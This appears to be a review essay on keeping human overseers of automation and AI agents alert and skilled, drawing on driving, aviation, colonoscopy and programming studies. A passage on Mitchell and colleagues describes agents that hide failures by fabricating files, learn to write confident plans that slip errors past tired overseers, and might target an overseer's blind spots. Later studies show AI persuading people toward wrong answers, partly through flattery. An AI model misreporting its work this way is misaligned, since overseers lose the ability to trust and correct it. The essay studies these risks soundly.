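If involvement helps mainly by keeping people awake, almost any activity should help, even a quiz between approvals. Driving researchers have tested such activities as a remedy for passive fatigue, the tired and disengaged state that comes from having little to do while watching a system. They distinguish it from active fatigue, which comes from continuous demanding work.

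In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), Saxby, Matthews and colleagues had 168 students spend 10 or 30 minutes in a simulator. Some steered through gusts of wind, some drove normally and some watched the car drive itself. They all then drove by hand on a straight road, where a parked van pulled out in front of them.

Drivers who had been watching took 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 for those who had been driving normally and 1.16 for those who had been driving through gusts. A car at 60 miles an hour travels about 14 feet in the extra 0.16 seconds that watchers took compared with normal drivers. Most drivers in every group hit the van, including all 28 who had watched for 30 minutes. Before the van appeared, the watchers had held their lane more steadily than the drivers in gusts, so steering would have been a misleading measure of alertness.

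This is evidence that involvement in the task itself keeps people quicker to respond. *Mind the road* provides similar evidence. Drivers' responses in a hazard-detection task slowed slightly over time when the car was partly automated but stayed fairly stable when they drove by hand.

Giving people unrelated tasks to fill the time has a weaker record. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, Neubauer, Matthews and De Los Santos (2023) had 180 students spend 40 minutes driving by hand, steering a car that controlled its own speed, or watching a fully automated one. During two 10-minute periods, some answered trivia questions, some talked on the phone and some did neither. All of them then drove by hand, and two minutes later a van pulled out.

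Trivia and conversation left people less tired and helped those who were steering to steer more steadily, but neither made people brake sooner, and they had little effect on how often people braked. Three of the 60 manual drivers never braked, compared with 13 of the 60 people who had watched a fully automated car.

Other experiments had more encouraging results. Neubauer and colleagues cite their own 2012 study, in which texting or talking during the automated phase prevented the slower braking. They also cite a 2019 experiment in which drivers who had played a quiz braked sooner than drivers who had done a monotonous monitoring task, although both groups felt equally sleepy. This may be because the quiz helped or because the monotonous task did harm.

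Timing could explain some of the disagreement. In *The Relationship Between Cell Phone Use And Management Of Driver Fatigue*, Saxby, Matthews and Neubauer (2017) started the conversation after drivers had taken over. The conversation moderately improved their steering but didn't speed up their braking, and it made fatigued drivers less aware of how badly they were performing. The programmers who missed defects also had little sense that anything was wrong.

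Filler therefore restored alertness in some experiments but not in others, and none of them shows that it restored detection of a machine's errors. Braking for a van in plain view measures how fast people react to an obvious problem, while an overseer looking at the refund code has to work out that there is a problem. In the 2023 experiment, drivers also had to report a small symbol that appeared about every 10 minutes to signal an automation failure, but the published results cover fatigue, steering and braking, not how many symbols the drivers caught.

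Doing part of the real task has better support, because detection did improve in the engine-monitoring experiment, though nobody there tried filler for comparison.

### Making oversight a better job

Employers might also want active roles because passive ones are dull. Two studies by overlapping teams looked at how to make oversight better work.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most started by regrading every answer, which is about as active as an overseer can be, and found it inefficient and frustrating.

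On reflection, they preferred to look for the AI's weak spots or to check borderline cases where a wrong mark might fail a student. Some also liked the idea of checking the easiest or most fun answers. They then sketched interfaces. One left out the "accept" button for individual answers so that people wouldn't feel obliged to regrade them all. Another had a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders.

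The researchers combined these ideas with a model from work psychology, in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others and has a tolerable workload. They produced 12 design considerations and tried out interface changes based on them in the three-month study of university tutors. The tutors used the new interface for about three weeks. Faas and colleagues report that ratings of mastery rose for all but one of the eight tutors. Ratings of connection with other people stayed the same or fell for all but one, despite the popular feature for sharing cases.

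Neither study measured how many errors people caught. The workshops collected experiences, requirements and paper prototypes. Errors would have been hard to count in the tutors' case because the tutors had no agreed standard for how the learning assistant should behave. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation, then considered the opposite a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge has to set the standard, since no interface can supply it.

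More satisfying work could still help people catch errors in the long run. The tutors mentioned the oversight task less and less in their weekly meetings, and an overseer who has lost interest may stop reading carefully. But features that make the job pleasant can also draw attention away from errors. The tutors liked the filter that let them choose the most stimulating conversations, but the assistant's worst mistakes may have been in the boring ones. Workshop participants wanted an AI they could treat as a colleague, which the researchers warn could increase bias. In the meal experiment, people handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked least. Job satisfaction is worth measuring, but it can't replace measuring how well people catch errors.

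### What a trial would have to measure

To test whether an active role works, researchers could randomly assign overseers to an active or a passive role and seed the work with known errors. The errors should include silent defects and some kinds that the active role doesn't specifically ask about. For example, overseers who have to list the files a change should touch might do well only at spotting wrong files. Both groups should face the same errors because difficulty varies widely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks.

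The trial would also have to be larger. Suppose passive overseers catch 40% of errors and active ones catch 55%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 170 independent opportunities to catch an error in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if each person had several opportunities. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 opportunities in total.

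False alarms matter as much as catches. In this invented example, each group reviews 1,000 changes, of which 20 contain errors:

| | Errors caught | Correct changes wrongly flagged | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8 of 20 (40%) | 78 of 980 (8%) | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| Active | 11 of 20 (55%) | 147 of 980 (15%) | 1.16 | 0.46 |

The active group catches three more errors than the passive group, but it also raises 69 more false alarms. It objects more readily but is no better at telling errors from correct work. An employer could perhaps get the same result by telling passive overseers to be more suspicious.

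Sessions should last long enough for attention to fade. In laboratory vigilance tasks, most of the decline in attention comes within half an hour. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers' responses began to decline after about 40 minutes of automated driving. A 20-minute trial could therefore overstate how well passive oversight would work over a working day. It could also overstate the benefits of an active role that people find exhausting after two hours. Researchers should place errors both early and late in each session and repeat the sessions over several weeks, since a routine may hold people's interest only while it is new.

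Finally, the passive group must have as much time per item as the active group. If people spend five minutes on each change without writing predictions and ten minutes with them, any improvement might come from the extra time. Another group could spend the extra five minutes on a quiz, which would show whether involvement in the task does more than keep people alert.

The researchers should also record what passive overseers catch at their normal pace, because an employer could spend the extra time on a second reviewer instead. Suppose one passive reviewer catches 40% of errors in five minutes and one active reviewer catches 55% in 10. Two passive reviewers working separately would catch 64% in the same total time if their misses were unrelated. Two people tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the actual figure would be lower. The trial could measure it by giving some changes to two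 passive reviewers.

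## Whether overseers keep the skill to judge

A second reviewer helps only if both reviewers can still tell good work from bad. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skill once they stop doing a job by hand. Overseers of AI could similarly lose the knowledge they need to recognize its mistakes.

The main views of oversight differ on how to keep overseers from losing the skill to judge. Pilots might keep their knowledge fresh by following the flight mentally. Overseers who do part of the task, or answer before seeing the AI's output, get regular practice. Those who make only a few important decisions get little practice on the job and need to get it elsewhere. Planted errors can show that someone's judgment is slipping, but probably do less to restore it.

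### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time, most of it in highly automated aircraft. The researchers took away different parts of the automation. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but never pointed out a problem.

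The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, even though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows pilots which way to steer. Without these aids, the pilots missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds during the arrival, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses.

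Navigation was much worse. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg of the route. Without it, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway with no significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Nearly all could still use the equipment to tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

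The researchers also turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but often couldn't deal with it. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had another altimeter that worked. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

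A 1971 experiment had found the same division between skills. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations. An overseer needs these mental skills more than the manual ones.

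### Whether following along preserves skill

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots' thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the route while the computer navigates, and lose them through disuse if they don't.

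If that is right, it strengthens the case for active roles, because overseers could stay skilled by working out what the AI should do next, without taking back any of the work. A passive role would do lasting harm to their skill, in addition to the errors they miss at the time.

The correlation doesn't prove this, because the researchers measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same session. A pilot who concentrates poorly might daydream while the computer navigates and also lose track when navigating by hand, without having lost any skill. Or a pilot who was always weak at navigation might find the computer's work hard to follow and give up. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so there is no way to tell how much skill each had lost. With only 16 pilots, the measured correlation was 0.56, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to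 0.8.

In a better test, researchers would ask a random half of a group of pilots to follow their flights actively for several months, for instance by calculating each descent before looking at the computer's answer. They would then test both halves without automation. Casner and colleagues want research on whether active monitoring preserves skill, but they doubt that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

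### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medicine provides evidence from before and after AI was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

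| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They concluded that regular use of AI might make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

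But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, a few weeks after the centers introduced the AI. The centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

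The detection rate with AI adds to this doubt. A randomized trial had found that this AI system increases detection by about a fifth, yet doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors' own performance had fallen and the AI only partly made up for it, but a change in the patients would produce the same figures.

The speed of the fall is also surprising. The doctors had careers averaging nearly 28 years, and they averaged only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each in the months studied. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to dismiss other trends over time, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of skill.

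The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to AI help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The remedy depends on the cause, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully could start again right away, while one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs retraining.

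In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose a more favorable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors with a reliable AI might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. In their view, this would become unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy stayed the same. That fits their reading, but these adenomas were rare, and nobody measured where the doctors' effort went.

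Other evidence is thin and inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts that study with a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor deskilling. The results may depend on what is measured. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* counts colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so it could miss a decline limited to smaller ones. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two coauthors described their own study as a way of generating hypotheses. That is fair, and it is too early to treat the six-point fall as an expected effect of using AI.

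### Learning to program with an assistant

The pilots and doctors had learned their work before automation took over part of it, but newcomers may never learn it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

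The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill an overseer of a programming agent most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to solve them. Unlike the colonoscopy study, this was a randomized experiment, so the AI very likely caused the lower scores.

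The scores also varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
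| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These scores and the gap between the groups imply that people without AI averaged about 66%, so those who asked the AI for explanations learned about as much as those without it. Those who relied on the AI to check their code learned least and took longest, which is a bad sign for overseers who ask an agent whether its own work is correct.

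Programmers who retyped the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so retyping doesn't seem to teach much. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been people who would have learned more anyway. Assigning people to ask for explanations would show whether asking itself helps.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it, but argues that they may do more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, they need to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. He calculates that AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who spent their time retyping code. He also suspects that nothing replaces working through code slowly by hand. For oversight, that doubt matters more than the total amount learned,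 because someone who knows a little about many parts of a system may still miss a subtle bug in one of them.

The experiment lasted about an hour, used an old model (GPT-4o) and gave participants no reason to remember Trio afterwards. It shows that AI can hinder learning a skill, but it doesn't test whether experts lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than chat assistants because agents leave people even less to do.

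### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents get fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build knowledge, so they gradually lose the abilities they need to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, which documents complacency, reports of weaker critical thinking and some loss of skill among people who use automation heavily. One study they cite found reduced connectivity between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people whose job is to check AI. Mitchell and colleagues treat these as one role because the user of an agent usually does both. That makes sense for a programmer who approves commands while building a website,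 but less so for a full-time reviewer, who might even improve by studying hundreds of an agent's mistakes.

They also propose that careless oversight could make future agents harder to oversee, through a feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves the agent's plans without examining them.
2. The developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work and trains the agent to get more of them.
3. The agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
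4. Those plans give overseers less reason to think, so they approve even more carelessly.

An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans contain an error, whether the agent writes them in detail or in a short, confident style. Overseers approve all the correct plans, but they reject five of the ten faulty plans when the plans are detailed and only one when they are short. The detailed style therefore gets 95% approval and the short style 99%. Training on approval favors the short style, even though overseers miss nine errors with it instead of five.

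Mitchell and colleagues call this a *potential* loop. They cite evidence for parts of it, including research finding that users prefer and trust models that agree with them too readily, and cases where agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. They also suggest that an agent could learn which failures a particular overseer is likely to miss, but they document neither this nor the complete loop. Before training on human approvals, a developer can guard against both by comparing the approvals with an independent measure of oversight, such as how many planted errors the same people catch. Training mainly on feedback from other AI systems would also weaken the loop, because human approvals would count for less.

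Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. They add that reports of declining attention are already accumulating, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

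The reply shows that people will find it difficult to adapt to agents, but not that they can't. We would expect early reports of trouble whether or not people later adapted. Adapting probably depends on feedback. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues did better after learning how their first solutions had done, though feedback may not be the only reason. A person who approves commands all day seldom gets such feedback.

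### Unaided work, rotation and simulators

Working without AI at regular intervals is the most direct way to maintain skill. It aims to preserve knowledge over months and years, whereas a short return to manual control during a session mainly refreshes attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it so that an organization always has someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. Aviation regulators already have rules of this kind. In the United States, pilots may not fly under instrument flight rules after more than six months without practice.

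Nobody knows how much unaided work an overseer of AI needs to stay skilled. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, which is probably more than any employer would want to require. If they lost skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. If they only searched less carefully, more unaided work might not help unless somebody measured their results and told them.

Unaided work can also harm the people it serves, though a programmer who fixes one bug a week by hand loses only time. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. The real harm may be smaller, since many observational studies have found no benefit from AI.

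Rotating overseers to a different job rests their attention but gives them no practice in the work they oversee. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which provides both rest and practice. Frequent rotation of either kind could leave overseers poorly informed about the agent's work.

Simulators let people practice handling failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, but the training has to include unfamiliar failures. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they had practiced dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. A software company could avoid this by giving reviewers copies of past projects with a different fault each time, sometimes in the agent's own report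 of its work.

### What medicine can copy from airlines

In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues, who include clinicians and Lufthansa flight-safety experts, consider which of these practices would suit medicine. They point out that hospitals have already borrowed checklists and blame-free incident reporting from aviation, and think hospitals could also copy the way airlines maintain skill. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good, and doctors could likewise do a minimum number of cases without AI. European Union rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Some eye surgeons already rehearse a dangerous complication of cataract surgery, but hospitals organize such drills irregularly.

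Ong and colleagues also propose unannounced breaks from AI to test whether doctors can manage without it. A surprise break tests ordinary readiness better than a scheduled exam, but it should happen where somebody can step in. Trainees may never acquire the skill, so Ong and colleagues suggest restricting AI for trainees until they have shown basic competence. The experiment with Trio supports some caution, although the programmers who asked for explanations learned well with AI.

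Other airline practices are harder to transfer to medicine. Aircraft of one model are nearly identical, while patients differ and make their own choices, so simulations cover less of what a doctor will face. Airlines also have well-funded central regulators who can impose training, whereas health care is more fragmented. Hospitals seldom test doctors' diagnostic accuracy after they qualify, though Britain's diabetic eye screening program regularly tests the people who grade its images. Without such tests, a hospital can't know whether a doctor's unaided skill is declining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, since a good combined score could hide that decline.

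Automatic landing systems also have clearer limits than language models. Manufacturers certify them for particular conditions, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use them outside those conditions. If pilots stop understanding what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step until they do. A language model can give a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, with no alert when a case is beyond its competence. A doctor who followed the pilots' rule would first have to notice that something was wrong, which takes the knowledge that unaided practice is meant to preserve.

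## Whether results from cockpits hold for AI

Pilots can notice that an autopilot has gone wrong because they know what the aircraft should be doing, such as holding an assigned altitude or keeping the engine at a safe temperature. Most of the evidence for active roles comes from people watching machines with known target states like these. Much of the work people give to AI has no such target. A shopkeeper who asks an agent whether to open a second shop can't name the right answer in advance, so people disagree about whether the airlines' remedies would help with such work.

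### The case for transfer

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft argue in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Communications of the ACM) that designers of AI should learn from aviation because people have the same limits in both settings. Drawing on Bainbridge, they list four: people monitor automation poorly, take over from it badly, lose skills they don't use and trust automation too much.

Sellen and Horvitz's example of a bad takeover is a China Airlines flight in 1985. The pilot relied on the autopilot while dealing with a failed engine, became disoriented, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet. They also compare deference to a machine with deference to a captain. In the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, junior crew members were reluctant to challenge the captain. They advise designers to keep people engaged, mentally or physically, and to consider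 having the AI monitor the person instead, as a spelling checker does.

Later evidence, such as the declining vigilance of Anthropic's testers, supports Sellen and Horvitz on the limits of human overseers. But remedies that work in cockpits may not work for AI, even if people have the same weaknesses in both settings. A break helps tired people whatever they are watching, whereas asking them to predict a system's next state helps only if they can predict it. Sellen and Horvitz themselves warn that today's AI is more complex than earlier automation and can produce plausible falsehoods.

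### Work without a flight plan

Ong and colleagues describe how pilots record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. If the plan lists 9 tonnes of fuel at some point and the gauge reads 8.2, the crew has a definite discrepancy to explain. The report on the second shop, however, could take many forms and still be good. This variety weakens the pilots' method most, because comparing requires a prediction precise enough to be wrong. It also weakens the method of judging first, since an overseer whose draft differs from the agent's may only have written another good report.

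Overseers could create a target by listing the requirements the work must meet. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. The interface supplied the list, so the study can't show whether people do better when they write their own. The researchers also noticed that users' criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed over time, whereas an assigned altitude stays the same until a controller changes it.

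Still, most open-ended work has some parts with a right answer. The shopkeeper can look up the rent and opening costs before reading the report. The pilots' method works for those figures, but the recommendation needs a different kind of check.

A cockpit also gives each reading a fixed place, so a dead display leaves a visible blank, whereas a text that omits a step can look complete. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of AI reasoning, some with deliberate errors. A contradiction multiplied the odds that a reader would report an error by about 13, an invented fact by about 12, and a missing step by only about four. Some readers may have considered the missing steps too obvious to need stating. Even so, the result is a reason to list what a text should contain before reading it.

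### More output than anyone can read

An AI agent produces pages of text and code, which is far more to check than a pilot's few instruments. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company, where employees use them heavily, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

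The ratio depends on how the researchers counted. They included only sessions that employees started themselves, added up the hours of agents running at the same time, and assumed a 40-hour week for every employee, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). In the research departments alone, the ratio was 19 to 1.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. For non-technical staff as a whole, it would take half the working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

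| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so engineers couldn't read all of it even without sleeping. The estimate assumes 250 words a minute, which is comfortable for ordinary prose, but checking code takes much longer. Nobody needs to read every abandoned draft, though, so the figures are a poor guide to how much checking the work requires.

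Employees responded by devoting more of their sessions to "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing them or building dashboards to watch them. The share rose from 10% to 22%, though this is a rough measure because an automated classifier judged it from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Agents also spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person, which puts pressure on that person to answer quickly. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a cut finger.

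The study offers some reassurance about quality. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than handwritten code that the same person submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase. However, people delete or reverse only the errors they notice, so the agents' code may still contain more unnoticed defects. The company also hasn't released the underlying data.

### What one overseer can check in a day

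Suppose a team's agents finish 600 pieces of work a day, of which 12 (2%) contain an error, and one overseer has six hours for checking. In this invented example, reading and approving an item takes one minute, writing a prediction and comparing it takes five, and redoing the work takes 40:

| Role | Items per day | Share of the 600 | Errors among those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and approve | 360 | 60% | 7.2 |
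| Predict, then compare | 72 | 12% | 1.4 |
| Redo the work | 9 | 1.5% | 0.2 |

An overseer who predicts encounters a fifth as many errors as one who only reads, so must catch five times the share to find as many. If readers catch 10% of the errors they encounter, overseers who predict must catch 50% to match them. If readers catch 40%, overseers who predict would find fewer errors even if they caught every one they encountered. When there is far more work than anyone can check, an active role finds more errors only if passive reading catches very few or somebody chooses the items well. The disadvantage is greatest for overseers who redo the work, although redoing nine items a day may still maintain their skills.

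The simplest way to choose which items to check is at random. Over a five-day week, the overseer who predicts would check 360 of 3,000 items and encounter about seven errors. That is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 4%, so the sample gives a rough idea of how good the agents are. It can also reveal a large change. Suppose a manager investigates whenever a week's sample contains 13 or more errors. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the manager would notice within the first week about two times in three. With no change in the error rate, this rule would raise a false alarm about one week in 30.

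Random sampling is much worse at stopping a particular error. A single disastrous command has an 88% chance of falling outside the sample. Even if a week's sample contains no errors, there could still be more than 20 among the 3,000 items. If one item in 10,000 does serious harm, the agents would produce about 15 such items in a 250-day working year, and the overseer would see about two. These figures assume that the overseer recognizes every error in the sample, which the experiments on active roles give no reason to expect.

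### A colleague and a user in a hurry

The pilot monitoring checks a colleague, and both have trained for the job. A person using an agent often has no colleague to help and wants the task finished. This makes speaking up, which is part of the pilots' method, less effective. When a pilot asks "Are we slow?", the other pilot has to answer, but when a user suppresses a doubt about an agent's work, nobody is there to notice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer be someone who doesn't benefit from the output being approved.

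First officers hold back when a correction would embarrass the captain, but a user can contradict an AI agent without embarrassing anyone. Nobody has measured whether this offsets the user's wish to finish the task.

### A machine that gives reasons

Unlike an autopilot, which displays its mode without arguing for it, a language model can produce arguments for a wrong answer. This mainly threatens the practice of having people form their own judgment before they see the model's answer.

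In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of their answers with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the early conversations. The researchers used the last conversation to test how much participants still relied on the AI.

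When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them more often (48% of the time, compared with 38%).

Everyone in these experiments recorded an answer first, so a written commitment was not enough to protect them. One experiment comes close to the missing test of whether people switch because of an AI's reasons rather than its answer alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others discussed it with the AI, and the discussion was substantially more persuasive. In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

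The questions were deliberately hard. Each had two options, and students who tried them beforehand got only 47% right, so participants had little reason to trust their first answers. Professionals working in their own field might be less easily swayed. The benefit of feedback also strengthens the case for planting errors.

Written explanations seem less harmful than conversation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't meaningfully change overall accuracy. They made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't help people recognize its errors.

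### Overseers who know less than the AI

Airline pilots can fly the aircraft themselves, even if some of their skills have faded. A person who asks an agent for a contract or a statistical analysis may never have been able to produce one. Lacking that skill makes it harder for the person to keep part of the work and makes judging first less useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the AI was wrong in about 16% of its disagreements with an overseer who was right 90% of the time. If the overseer were right only 70% of the time, the AI would be wrong in fewer than 5% of them, and an overseer who saw that record would reasonably stop objecting.

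Inexperienced people are also easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong:

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
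|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with good advice, so a hospital looking at ordinary results would have had little warning of how differently they handled bad advice. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI gave bad advice.

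An overseer with less general knowledge than the AI can know more about the specific case. A shopkeeper may know nothing about market research but know that the shop next door is about to close. For such overseers, an active role works best when it involves supplying facts and preferences that the AI doesn't have.

### What else airlines can offer

Active monitoring is only one of the airlines' safeguards. Several others, including standard procedures, limits on working hours and blame-free incident reporting, don't need a target state. A rest rule helps someone reviewing essays as much as someone watching an altimeter. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar measures for AI, including enforced breaks and shifts that divide a long task among several overseers. They also propose audits that compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log.

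Incident reporting might matter more for AI than for aircraft. One overseer who sees an odd error can't tell whether it is a fluke, but an organization that collects such reports can find out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* outlines how this could work in air traffic control: experienced controllers keep testing the AI, compare notes across sectors to find common errors, and decide in which situations to use it. Developers would then look for the causes of those errors in the logged data.

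Airlines can also test the machine more thoroughly before anyone has to watch it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the simulator course that trainee controllers must pass, with human instructors helping to grade them. Such testing reduces the burden on the overseer, but it relies on an agreed standard of good control, and open-ended work often has no comparable standard.

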